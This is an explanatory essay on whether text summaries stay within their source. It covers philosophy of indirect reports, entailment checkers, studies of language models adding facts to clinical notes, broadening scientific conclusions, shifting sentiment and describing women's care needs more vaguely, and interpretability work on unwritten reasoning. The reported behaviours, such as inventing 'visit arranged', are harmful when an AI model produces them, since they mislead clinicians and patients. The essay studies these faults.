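| "It's awfully stuffy in here" | she would like you to open a window | No | Doubtful |
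| "Bob and Carla passed the exam" | either Carla passed or pandas are cute | Yes | No |

Whether dropping a word misleads depends on the conversation. If the speaker had called her nachos delicious, a reporter could normally leave out "delicious". Leaving out "low-fat" is grammatically the same change, but it reverses the answer to the question about healthy food. In the clinic, "visit requested" is enough for a pharmacist who wants to know whether anyone is following up, but not for the colleague planning Tuesday's round.

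Adding a word can also be harmless, though a report normally can't turn "a woman" into "a beautiful woman." When a friend asks Albert how his arm is and he answers, "I'll have surgery tomorrow," Cappelen and Lepore think it correct to report that he'll have surgery on his arm. The friend's question already makes it clear that Albert is talking about his arm.

The report about Maryanne depends on facts that the professor didn't mention. One is that she belongs to the class. Another is that every student who doesn't fail passes. Davies points out in *A (contingent) content-parthood analysis of indirect speech reports* that this isn't true if students can also get a mark such as "must retake". A program that looked Maryanne up in an old class list might report that the professor said something about somebody else's student.

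Wieland finds the report about the stuffy room natural on one reading and unnatural on another. The speaker may well have wanted the window open, but she could reasonably object that she didn't say so. Her wish is an implicature. Unlike Maryanne's pass, it doesn't follow from her words even when the listener knows the relevant facts.

Cappelen and Lepore accept one report that makes almost the same mistake as "visit arranged". Billy says that he wants to visit his mother and father during the holidays. A reporter talking to cynics who think nobody visits family any more can say, "Billy says that he will visit his family these holidays." The cynics doubt that anyone still cares to go, so the difference between wanting to visit and planning to visit matters little to them. The same sentence would mislead Billy's mother, who has to decide how much food to buy.

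A reporter in conversation can therefore change a good deal, as long as the audience's question still gets the same answer. A summariser often has no such question to guide the rewording. The line in Mrs Okafor's record has to serve a pharmacist this afternoon and perhaps a hospital doctor next year, and a rewording that is fine for one may mislead the other.

Some philosophers would reply that the looser reports are useful but strictly false, because "said that" requires the same content. Cappelen and Lepore answer that nobody has given a good reason to overrule ordinary speakers. A clinic could still adopt the stricter standard for its records, but it would then have to decide what counts as the same content.

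### Saying the same thing

The philosopher Donald Davidson's *On Saying That* (1968) analyses "Galileo said that the earth moves" as two utterances. The first is "Galileo said that", in which "that" points forward to the second, "The earth moves." The report is true if something Galileo uttered and the reporter's second utterance make Galileo and the reporter "samesayers". Galileo need not have spoken English. Biro's *What Galileo Said* (2021) stresses that samesaying is a relation between utterances rather than sentences, so the two sentences don't have to be synonymous.

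Repeating a speaker's exact words doesn't guarantee samesaying. In Davidson's example, a man says, "There's a hippopotamus in the refrigerator." He adds that it is roundish, has a wrinkled skin and costs a dime, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. He clearly means an orange, so reporting that he said there is a hippopotamus in the refrigerator would be wrong. To decide what one sentence means, the reporter has to consider what else the man says and what he could sensibly believe. Davidson thinks the evidence sometimes leaves several reports equally correct, even though they aren't synonymous. If the nurse calls everything on a prescription "tablets", including eye drops, then "didn't take her medicine" reports what the nurse meant more accurately than a summary that repeats "tablets".

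Replacing a phrase with a perfect synonym can fail too. Cappelen and Lepore imagine Benson saying, "A fortnight is two weeks." If a reporter replaces "a fortnight" with its synonym, the result is "Benson said that two weeks are two weeks", which nobody would accept as an account of what Benson taught in class. Capone (2010), in *On the social practice of indirect reports*, points out that Benson was explaining a word, and that the explanation is lost in the report. Wieland (2016) similarly holds that a reporter needs, among other abilities, to understand both the content of the speech and what the speaker was doing with it. If the nurse had dictated "Ask for a visit on Tuesday" as an instruction to the office, "visit requested" would record a request that nobody had yet made.

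Davidson leaves samesaying unanalysed, so his account names the standard but gives no way to apply it. Under Capone's test, a paraphrase is fair if the original speaker, on hearing it, would not take issue with it. A stronger version also requires that the speaker would not object to its style.

One objection is that reporters often use words the speaker would avoid. John says that a certain man is coming to the party, and the reporter says, "John said that jerk is coming." John might answer that he doesn't know why anyone would call the man a jerk, but that he did say the man was coming. Capone replies that this answer is still a complaint, and that the principle does not apply when the audience can tell which words are the reporter's own. A referee raised a harder case, in which the speaker wrongly believes that Sam is a woman and so rejects a report that calls Sam "he". Capone answers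 that an objection counts only if the speaker is entitled to make it. This seems right, but it means that a speaker's actual approval no longer settles whether a report is acceptable.

A clinic could apply the test by showing the nurse each summary before filing it. She would probably catch "visit arranged", but she might let "non-compliant" through if she habitually uses that word for patients who miss doses, and a pharmacist could still read it as a refusal. Because she knows what she meant, it is hard for her to notice how a stranger will read the words. The daughter would also have to approve the report of what she said about the stairs, and the clinic is unlikely to ring her back to ask.

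### Keeping to what the source entails

Strict entailment seems to offer a standard that doesn't depend on the audience or the speaker. It rules out the examples of the beautiful woman, the open window and "visit arranged". It also rules out the example of Maryanne's pass, unless the program may use outside facts. However, it permits dropping "low-fat", since someone who had low-fat nachos did have nachos. Abreu Zavaleta's panda example shows that it also permits additions that are true only because they are weak.

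Davies adapts an idea from the philosopher Kit Fine to exclude such additions. A verifier of a statement is a state of the world that makes it true and contains nothing irrelevant to its truth. A falsifier makes it false in the same exact way. P is then part of the content of Q when three conditions hold:

- Every verifier of Q includes a verifier of P.
- Every verifier of P is included in some verifier of Q.
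- Every falsifier of P includes a falsifier of Q.

Let Q be "Bob and Carla passed" and P be "Carla passed". Any state in which both passed includes Carla's pass, her pass is included in such a state, and her not passing makes Q false, so all three conditions hold. Now let P be "Carla passed or pandas are cute". Pandas being cute verifies P by itself, but no state that exactly verifies Q includes it, so the second condition fails.

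To allow the report about Maryanne, Davies lets parthood depend on the facts. If she is in the class and the professor passes everyone who doesn't fail, then the claim that she passed is part of the claim that nobody failed. This fits how people talk, but whether a summary stays within its source then depends on facts the source doesn't mention.

The account also excludes whatever a speaker takes for granted. If Nick says, "Amy came back," we wouldn't normally report him as saying that Amy went away. When the nurse uses the word "again", she takes for granted that Mrs Okafor has missed her tablets before. A program that followed Davies couldn't write "the nurse said that the patient has missed doses before", although a colleague may need to know that more than anything else in the note. A program that followed strict entailment could record the earlier missed doses.

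So entailment is a workable limit on content, and a summary that respects it is non-inferential in content, but the program may still have made inferences to produce it. In logic, even the step from "A and B" to "A" uses a rule of inference, called conjunction elimination. Even if that step counts as copying, because the source already states A, the program has to derive "A relative rang" from "Her daughter rang". Some cuts are also unsafe. "She can't climb the stairs and carry her shopping" doesn't entail "She can't climb the stairs", because she may manage them with her hands free. The program has to recognise that "can't" covers both halves before it knows that cutting one of them is unsafe. Limiting a summary to entailed content therefore limits the program to safe inferences, and it still has to tell which ones are safe.

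### How software tests for entailment

Developers can't have a person check every summary, so they use software. One common kind uses a model trained on thousands of labelled pairs of texts to estimate the probability that the source entails a given summary sentence. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple version for long documents, which scores each summary sentence against every source sentence, keeps the highest score for each summary sentence, and averages those scores.

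Suppose the three sentences in a summary of the nurse's note score 0.96 ("The patient didn't take her tablets"), 0.98 ("Her daughter rang") and 0.31 ("A visit is arranged"). These made-up scores average 0.75, so a clinic that accepts any summary averaging above 0.5 would file this one with its false sentence. Comparing sentences one at a time also gives some correct sentences low scores. "The daughter said that Mrs Okafor can't manage the stairs" draws on two sentences of the note, neither of which supports it alone. A checker that reads the whole note at once, as many newer ones do, can avoid this second problem.

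Any such checker depends on what its makers count as entailment. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2005) gave an influential definition in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, a competition for programs. A text T entails a hypothesis H if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". They assumed this reader has an ordinary understanding of language and ordinary background knowledge. The definition suits a search engine or a question-answering program, whose users want sensible conclusions. But it is circular as a test of whether a summary avoids inference, because it allows any inference that most readers would make. If most people take "didn't take her tablets again" to mean that Mrs Okafor is refusing them, a checker trained on their answers will accept "refused".

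Readers also disagree about what a sentence implies. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had about 50 people judge each of about 500 sentence pairs from standard test sets, using a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was, given the first. If the disagreements had come from carelessness, the answers should have clustered around one value, but for about a fifth of the pairs, two clusters fitted better. The disagreement persisted when the researchers collected more judgements and when they gave people more of the surrounding text.

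Averaging people's answers hides their disagreement. If half the clinic's staff think "non-compliant" certainly follows from the nurse's note and the other half think the note leaves it open, the average answer is "probably", which nobody gave. A checker trained on one label per example learns whichever answer got the most votes. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, gathered 100 labels for each of several thousand examples. The best models of the time almost always matched the majority where people agreed, but did little better than guessing where people were divided. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) traced such disagreement partly to sentences with more than one reasonable meaning and partly to vague instructions, so better instructions can remove only some of it.

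A clinic could use the strict definition instead and train its checker on the judgements of people who accept only what must be true if the source is. The checker would then catch "refused" and "arranged", but it would also reject many ordinary paraphrases, because someone who tries hard enough can usually imagine a situation in which the source is true and the paraphrase isn't.

### Exact quotation

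Quotation avoids paraphrase. If the record reads *Nurse: "Mrs Okafor didn't take her tablets again"*, and the nurse said those words, the entry is correct whatever she meant by them. It is also correct if she was mistaken about the tablets, because it records only what she said.

A program can quote some words and reword the rest, as in *Patient "didn't take her tablets again"; visit requested*, so that readers can see which words are the nurse's. Capone mentions that a reporter may quote only part of what somebody said because the whole is too long, because the exact wording of one passage matters, or to keep a distance from an offensive phrase. Partial quotation relies on a convention that is stricter in some settings than in others. Wieland notes that journalists and academics expect the words inside quotation marks to be exact, but that everyday speakers who announce a quotation often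 aim for looser accuracy.

Quoted words can still change meaning in a new context. Picazo (2021), in *Homophonic Reports and Gradual Communication*, describes a case where Anne is sorting apples, some of which have a fungus that turns the flesh red. She cuts one open and says, "The apple is red." Later, Emma comes home hungry and asks whether the thing on the table is a red apple. Repeating Anne's words to Emma would mislead her, because she would think of the skin. Quotation marks wouldn't help unless somebody also told her about the fungus.

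Picazo thinks people can usually repeat a sentence safely, because speaker and reader share a lot of background and the reader rarely needs the full meaning. That is reasonable for two nurses at the same clinic, who both know what "a visit" involves, but less so for a hospital doctor who reads the sentence a year later and must work out which Tuesday the nurse meant and who "I" was.

Quoting the whole note doesn't shorten it. It also leaves unclear who each "she" is in the nurse's sentence "She said she can't manage the stairs". An editor would usually add the names in square brackets, as in "She [the daughter] said she [Mrs Okafor] can't manage the stairs". Unless the nurse has supplied the names, whoever adds them has to infer them.

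## What language models add when they summarise

The line in Mrs Okafor's record is a made-up example, so it can't show how often real models write things like "visit arranged". Researchers measure this by comparing a model's summary with the original text. Most of the published comparisons tested models from 2023 to 2025, which have since been replaced by better models.

### Additions and omissions in clinical notes

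The test closest to the nurse's case comes from general practice. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments, each on 25 transcripts of mock consultations. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the clinical notes in nearly all of the experiments. Doctors then checked every sentence in the notes against the transcripts, and vice versa. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something that the transcript didn't support. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) contained something relevant that the note left out.

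The two percentages have different bases, so counts per note are easier to compare. An average note had 0.4 sentences with additions and 3.8 omissions. The additions were rarer, but the doctors judged that 44% of them could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, compared with 17% of the omissions.

Asgari and colleagues sorted the additions into four kinds. The examples here apply their definitions to the nurse's note.

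| Kind | What the model does | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | States something that the source doesn't mention | 82 | "Daughter will collect a new prescription" |
| Negation | Denies a relevant fact | 56 | "No difficulty with stairs" |
| Contextual | Mixes up unrelated topics | 33 | "Daughter not taking her tablets" |
| Causality | Supplies a cause that nobody gave | 20 | "Tablets missed because of the stairs" |

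The serious additions were most common in the note's plan section, where "visit arranged" would go.

Notes in this study had about 29 sentences each, so if the 1.47% of sentences with additions were spread at random, about one note in three would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁹ ≈ 35%). *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published rates. Differences in counting probably explain part of that spread. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* (2025), models made something up in 23–25% of cases when they summarised reports of stroke procedures, most often the side of the blood vessel.

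The wording of the prompt made a large difference. A change of prompt between two experiments cut the serious additions in 25 notes from 4 to 1 and the serious omissions from 24 to 10. Among other things, the better prompt let GPT-4 give a problem's status as "unknown" if the transcript didn't mention it, much like an "unclear" option on the clinic's form. Another change, which made the model list the facts before writing, raised the serious additions to 25.

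People also add things. In one of the 18 experiments, clinicians wrote the notes, and the reviewers found slightly more additions in them than in GPT-4's notes but fewer omissions. Asgari and colleagues also cite Moramarco and colleagues (2022), who found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. On this evidence, a 2023 model with a good prompt was about as accurate as a clinician, at least on short mock consultations. Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, which makes software of this kind, so an independent replication would be useful.

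Some wider comparisons also favour the models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that people consider summarisation solved partly because studies have repeatedly found fewer made-up statements in models' summaries than in the human-written ones in test collections. It also warns that some of the enthusiasm is based on evaluations by other language models, which can be biased towards their own output.

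### Conclusions that get broader

A checker looking for invented facts may not notice when a summary overgeneralises from a real one. "Mrs Okafor doesn't take her tablets" sounds like the nurse's "didn't take her tablets again", but it describes a habit instead of particular missed doses.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this kind of stretching in 4,900 summaries of scientific work by ten models. They counted three changes:

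- **From a quantified statement to a generic.** A generic is an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". A finding about the adults in a trial becomes a finding about adults.
- **From past to present tense.** One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee did not result in significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat. In ChatGPT-3.5's summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
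- **From a finding to advice.** "Patients benefited from this therapy" becomes "doctors should recommend this therapy".

A summary can change a conclusion in several ways at once. One trial concluded that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and had no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim of safety, which the original conclusion didn't mention.

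Most of the summaries were of abstracts, 100 from medical journals and 100 from general science journals. By the researchers' criteria, 88 of the science abstracts already contained a broad conclusion, but only 20 of the medical ones did, so the medical abstracts are the better test of what models add. The table gives the number of summaries of the 100 medical abstracts that contained a broad conclusion, which would be 20 for a model that changed nothing.

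| Model | Tested | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 2024 | 19 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2024 | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2024 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 2024 | 51 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | March 2025 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | March 2025 | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | March 2025 | 65 | 80 |
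| LLaMA 3.3 70B | March 2025 | 89 | 93 |

When simply asked for a summary, LLaMA 3.3 broadened the conclusions of 71 of the 80 abstracts that had kept them narrow. None of the 2025 models narrowed conclusions more than 5% of the time.

Peters and Chin-Yee report that summaries by GPT-3.5 and the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, and they recommend Claude for summarising science. The recommendation looks sound for Claude 2 and 3.5, but less so for 3.7, whose summaries contained twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts. The ratio was almost the same for ChatGPT-4.5, which they count as significantly different. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, on either side of the usual cut-off of 0.05, and neither meets the stricter cut-off of 0.025 that they set for this analysis.

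When the prompt told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled overall, though Claude 3.5 improved slightly. Asking them to work step by step made no significant difference. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software draws each token, helped. At zero, where the software nearly always takes the most probable token, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

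Peters and Chin-Yee suggest several causes. Models learn from papers whose authors overgeneralise, and the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident ones that seem to apply widely. Telling a model to avoid inaccuracy might even backfire, like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant. Their experiment can't distinguish between these causes, because it compares finished texts. The change it found from "was" to "is" could have come from any of them, or from several at once.

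They also compared models with experts, using 100 full-length medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. Versions of GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the same articles. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained broad conclusions, but the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

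This figure is easy to misread because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at 76%, which is less than twice as many. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the announcement from Peters's own Utrecht University, describes the chatbots as "nearly five times as likely" to generalise broadly. People also exaggerate research when they summarise it, and the *Journal Watch* experts may be more careful than most. They were also writing for clinicians, while nobody had told the models who their readers were.

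### Whether a broader statement is a mistake

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the study measures a change in wording and treats it as an error. Abstracts are the most guarded part of a paper, and scientists routinely make much broader claims in the discussion section than many of these summaries did. Readers want a summary to help them make sense of the research, so some broadening may be part of summarising. The study cannot distinguish an exaggeration from an inference most scientists would accept.

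Peters and Chin-Yee partly agree. They accept that generics and the present tense can make science easier to follow, and that the public reasonably wants to know what a result means now for people outside the trial. They did not judge whether any broad conclusion was true. But they argue that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get that text's conclusions, which its authors may have kept narrow because the evidence didn't support broader ones.

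Which of them is right depends on the reader. Someone who wants to know roughly what dulaglutide is for loses little from LLaMA's version. A doctor deciding whether to continue it for a second year needs to know that the result covered only 26 weeks. But Grawitch in effect concedes that the summary didn't avoid inference, since a reasonable inference from the trial is still an inference. The reader of the summary can't tell that it came from the model and not from the trial report.

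*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested how different readers interpret such sentences. It presented 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. It also collected 50 sets of answers each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both from 2025. Every conclusion came in three versions: a generic, one in the past tense, and one hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people.

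Laypeople interpreted the generics more broadly than the relevant experts did, and the models' ratings were higher still. Compared with laypeople, biomedical researchers rated generics 0.48 points lower and psychologists 0.32 lower, while ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 higher and DeepSeek 0.53 higher. A finding can therefore be broadened twice, first when the model turns it into a generic and again when a lay reader takes that generic to cover more people than the scientist would have meant.

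The same study also weakens the case for one of the earlier study's three categories, the change from past to present tense, because laypeople also read past-tense conclusions much more broadly than experts did. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025) found no difference in how widely readers thought generic and past-tense headlines applied, although adding "some" narrowed their reading a little. Changing "was" to "is" may therefore mislead the public less than it seems to, and asking a chatbot for the past tense, as Utrecht University advises, may not protect them much.

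Peters and colleagues also asked how best to report a significant result of medium size. Of the people who chose a wording, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% preferred "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the version without "This study suggests that" in 52% of its answers. However, the earlier study classed a summary as too broad if it contained a generic, even after "the study suggests that", so it would have classed the wording most people preferred as too broad.

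It isn't clear whether current models still broaden claims. ChatGPT-5's preference for bare generics suggests that they did in late 2025, but a model's stated preferences may not match the summaries it writes, just as GPT-4o's ratings of importance didn't match its own. Grawitch informally tried the three prompts from the 2025 study on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a single article, and the broadening did not reliably appear. The 89 for LLaMA 3.3 describes a model that few people would now choose, so the obvious next step is to run the same 100 abstracts through the models of 2026.

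### Changes of tone

A summary can also change the tone of its source without adding a false statement. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) studied summaries of 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast news interviews. Four small or older models wrote the summaries (GPT-3.5-turbo, two versions of Llama 3, and Phi-3-mini), and GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases.

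One reviewer liked a Samsung tablet's apps and wallpapers, found it fast and attractive, and enjoyed it most of the time, but was returning it because it had too little storage. GPT-3.5's summary included the apps, the complaints and the return but left out the tablet's speed and looks, and the sentiment label changed from neutral to negative. The review supports everything in the summary, and "negative" is arguably a fair label for a customer who is returning the tablet.

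Most of the changes were into or out of neutral. In the interviews, between 9% and 13% of summaries went from negative to neutral, and between 7% and 9% went from neutral to negative. Outright reversals occurred in under 1% of interviews for every model.

The headline figure probably overstates the problem. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, was right 92% of the time when checked against the star ratings of 500 reviews. If it mislabels 8% of texts at random, it will give a source and its summary different labels in about 15% of cases even when their tone is identical (2 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.147). The measured rate on reviews was between 14.5% and 16% for three of the four models. The judge's mistakes on a review and its summary are unlikely to be fully independent, so its errors alone would probably produce a rate below 15%, but much of the effect on reviews could still be noise. The rates for interviews,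 at 22–26%, and for Phi-3 on reviews, at 34.5%, are harder to attribute to the judge's errors.

As with accuracy, asking for an unbiased summary did not reliably help. When Alessa and colleagues told the models to preserve the original sentiment, the changes on reviews fell from 34.5% to 25.5% for Phi-3 but rose from 14.9% to 24.0% for the smaller Llama. The researchers did not test whether a changed tone affected anyone's decisions.

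### The same record with the gender changed

If a summary of Mrs Okafor's care plays down her needs, it is hard to prove that anything went wrong, because every summary leaves things out. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) addressed this by comparing summaries of the same descriptions with the gender swapped. He took 617 descriptions of older people's care needs, each 200 to 500 words long, from the files of a London council. Llama 3 rewrote each one, changing "Mrs Smith" and "she" to "Mr Smith" and "he", or the reverse. Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length, and descriptions that would not make sense for the other sex. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, from 2024, and BART and T5, from 2019, then summarised both versions under six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries.

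The two records in a pair contain the same facts except for gender, so a consistent difference between their summaries has no basis in the person's condition.

Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women in tone, topics or choice of words, but Gemma's showed many. Gemma used about 5% more physical health words and 8% more mental health words for men than for women. "Unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. Summaries about women more often opened by describing the document ("The text describes…"), while the matching summary about a man began with his needs.

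Some of the pairs are striking:

| Summary of the man's record | Summary of the woman's record |
|---|---|
| He had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 after a fall | She had "subsequent health complications" |
| He has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility | She is independent "despite her limitations" |
| He is unable to receive chemotherapy | Chemotherapy is "not recommended" |

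The evidence is that the differences went in the same direction across hundreds of records. A single pair proves little, because changing almost any word in a prompt can alter what a model writes.

Invented conditions explain almost none of this difference. Rickman checked the summaries for 54 medical terms and found 18 cases, out of nearly 1.6 million opportunities, in which a summary used a term that was missing from the original. Gemma mostly left out the women's conditions or described them vaguely. "Health complications" is true of anyone who had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, so a checker who tests each sentence for entailment would pass it. The woman's summary looks faithful unless someone compares it with the man's. A council that allocates care from such summaries could give her less help than a man with the same needs, even if every sentence in her file is true.

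The finding is limited to one council's records and to small models. Gemma has 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and Llama 3 has 8 billion. Llama 3 did not show the fault, so it is avoidable. But a clinic that uses a different model can't assume it will resemble Llama 3, and reading summaries one at a time would not reveal the difference.

Rickman's method identifies which detail of the input caused the difference, which comparing a summary with its source does not. It still doesn't show how Gemma got from the input to the output. Gemma might have learned that vaguer phrases tend to follow "Mrs", or it might have formed a picture of a healthier person and described that, and either process would produce the same two columns.

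## What a summarising model computes

Researchers have two ways to study how a model gets from the note to the summary. They can make it reason more or less before it writes and compare the summaries, or examine and alter its internal activity while it works. Both test the hope that a model told only to summarise does less than one told to reason.

### Telling a model to reason first

Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, gave GPT-4.1, a model that normally starts on its answer at once, 100 documents from each of eight collections. These included news stories, chat messages, scientific papers, parts of novels and tables of results. One prompt simply asked for a summary. Eight more elaborate methods made the model do one of the following:

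- think step by step
- copy out the key sentences before summarising
- write and answer questions about the document
- cite source sentences for each sentence of the summary
- summarise the document in chunks and combine the results
- plan the summary before writing it
- criticise its draft and revise it
- write several summaries and pick the best

They also gave the plain request to three reasoning models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Yuan and Zhang call this reasoning "implicit" because the prompt doesn't ask for it.

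Software scored each summary for its similarity to one written by a person and for its faithfulness to the source. These are some of the averages when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| System | Similarity to a human summary | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain request | 85.17 | 72.18 |
| GPT-4.1, chunks combined | 85.13 | 67.25 |
| GPT-4.1, draft revised | 85.70 | 60.13 |
| GPT-4.1, best of several | 86.17 | 60.03 |
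| o1 | 83.77 | 65.70 |
| o3 | 83.77 | 69.63 |
| GPT-5 | 82.51 | 72.86 |

The plain request produced more faithful summaries than all eight elaborate methods, and they were nearly as faithful as GPT-5's. The best of the elaborate methods gained only one point in similarity. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 led by much more, scoring 70.04 for faithfulness against 57.58 for the plain request.

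Yuan and Zhang conclude that quality and faithfulness trade off against each other, because the two scores correlate at −0.685 across the 12 systems (p = 0.014). Most of this correlation comes from the gap between GPT-4.1 and the three reasoning models. Among the nine GPT-4.1 systems alone, the same averages give a correlation of only about −0.28, which could easily be chance.

The automatic faithfulness scores also need some caution, because in every collection the scores for step-by-step thinking are identical with and without worked examples, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. Two PhD students also rated five of the systems from 1 to 5. They too put GPT-5 first for faithfulness, at 4.42, though it was the least concise of the five. The method that starts by copying out key sentences got 3.98 for faithfulness and only 2.77 for completeness.

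Extra steps can make a summary worse, as happened with a guide to cutting vegetables. The guide recommends pieces two to three inches long for cooking and allows longer ones for eating raw. The method that combined chunks applied the cooking length to everything. The method that first copied out key sentences left out the final cut. The summaries from the plain request and from GPT-5 largely kept the distinction, perhaps because they were written from the whole guide.

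More reasoning didn't reliably help either. When Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's reasoning setting from minimal to high, its summaries became less faithful and no more like the human ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, faithfulness on scientific papers rose from 0.88 with no reasoning to 0.98 with a small budget, then fell to 0.75 with a larger one. On the same papers, summaries made with the larger budget scored higher on a different faithfulness measure.

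On balance, the study suggests that summarising needs little written reasoning. GPT-4.1 did well without writing out any reasoning first. GPT-5 did reason first and was the most faithful system, but it is hard to credit its reasoning for that lead, because more reasoning made its summaries worse and it differs from GPT-4.1 in many other ways. The study leaves open how much GPT-4.1 inferred without writing anything down.

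### Steps that never reach the page

To choose a token, a language model passes long lists of numbers through a series of layers, and it can reach an unstated conclusion on the way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It might have first identified the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

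The researchers built a second model that imitates the first but has parts that are easier to interpret. These parts, called features, often correspond to a recognisable concept. By following which features activated which others, they found this route to the answer:

1. "Dallas" activates features for Texas.
2. "Capital" activates features that favour naming a capital.
3. The two groups together favour "Austin".

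They also found a shortcut that leads from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas. To check that the longer route mattered, they intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

Texas appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the model inferred it. The last step depends on that inference, so the model also carried out a short chain of reasoning without writing out the steps. The researchers selected this example from their successes, and they estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

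Models are uneven at this. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* excludes questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, the best models reached 80% when the hidden step was a country but only 5% when it was a year. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models can know both facts and still fail when the second step falls outside what their training covered.

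A summariser usually has an easier job because the facts it has to combine are in the same prompt. The nurse's sentences about the daughter's call and the stairs, for example, always appear together. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models that had learned two new facts from separate documents couldn't combine them without writing out the steps, but they could when both facts were in the same prompt.

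Newer models can do more. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, reliably add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Euler died without writing down either number first.

### Suppressing the unwritten steps

In July 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that tests summarising more directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a way to list the words that a model's internal activity is pushing it towards, whether or not it ever writes them. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

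J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

Here h_ℓ is the list of numbers at that layer, and h_final is the list at the last layer, at the same point in the text or later. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first affects the second, and E averages this over positions in 1,000 varied prompts. To read the model's activity at one point, they calculate

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the model's own table for turning its last layer's output into a score for each token. The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens at the top of the list are the ones that, on average, the activity would make the model more likely to write at some point.

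For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider" partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order. Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the hidden step produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

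The researchers call these patterns a workspace, after a theory in neuroscience about how information becomes available to the whole brain. They then suppressed the workspace in Sonnet 4.5 by removing the ten most active patterns at each point in the text, across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to write.

The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, answer multiple-choice questions, and copy answers to questions from a passage about as well as before. But its score on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and its summaries became much worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that the researchers had left intact.

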